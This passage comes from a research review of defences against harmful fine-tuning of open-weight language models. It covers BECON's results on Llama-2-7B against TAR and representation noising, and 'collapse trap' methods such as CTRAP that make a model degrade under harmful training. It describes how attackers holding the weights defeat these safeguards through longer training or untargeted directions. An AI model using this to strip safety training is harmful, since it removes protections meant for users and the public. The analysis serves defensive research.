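where G grows with the learning rate and with the squared lengths of the gradients along the way. If κ is 10,000 and the gradients are negligible, at least 74% of the loss remains after 1,000 steps. If the gradients are large, G can exceed the first term, and the bound then says nothing. Unlike the two bounds at the start of this section, this one can show that an attacker *needs* a certain number of steps. But like the rest of their theory, it doesn't strictly apply to language models, and it depends on gradients that the defender can't control after release.

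BECON, their defence described earlier, combines a high condition number with small gradients on harmful data. They tested both parts on Llama-2-7B in a setting where a company fine-tunes the model on a customer's maths examples, a fifth of which have been replaced by harmful ones. With ordinary safety training, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, keeping the gradients small reduced it to 10.4%, and BECON reduced it to 3.7%. With BECON, the model also learned more of the maths than with ordinary safety training.

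BECON protects much less once an attacker has the weights. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers after training only on harmful data.

| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | Representation noising | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

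Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". They suggest the similar final scores reflect the limit identified by Rosati's group. A simpler explanation is that all three models had lost nearly all their resistance, and that scores on this test rarely exceed about 55%. BECON doesn't rely on extreme curvature, so the theorem about singular values isn't needed to explain its failure.

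BECON reduces a model's usefulness less than SpecDef does. Models protected with BECON could still learn to classify news articles and film reviews. They did slightly worse at school maths, and their scores on two reasoning tests fell by about four points. BECON seems better suited than SpecDef to preventing accidents, because it still allows the harmless fine-tuning during which accidents happen.

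### Models built to collapse

Some developers want to ensure that harmful training can't succeed without breaking the whole model. *CTRAP* (2025) reports that selective unlearning slows harmful training at first, but that a capable model soon uses its general abilities to learn the harmful pattern anyway. Its method therefore targets those abilities. During safety training, the developer simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that, after such a step, it moves towards producing the same fixed token whatever the input. The released model behaves normally but is meant to collapse gradually as an attacker trains it further.

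*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) has the same aim. It shapes the model's gradients into "gradient traps", so that training on harmful data also degrades the model's general performance. It also mentions Token Buncher, a related defense against harmful reinforcement learning.

With these methods, a model's tolerance to weight changes becomes a problem for the defender. Most defences try to enlarge the region of weights where the safeguard holds, while a collapse trap shrinks the region where the safeguard fails but the model is still capable. The model has to be fragile to weight changes in the directions of harmful training and robust to changes in other directions.

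A trap, like TAR, depends on which attack the developer chooses to simulate. *CTRAP* makes the model unstable in directions "associated with harmful objectives (as defined during alignment)", but an attacker may train it in other directions. Rosati and colleagues left both defences out of their comparison, partly because neither had a public model to test. They also point out that harmful fine-tuning can still defeat these defences in the papers' own results.
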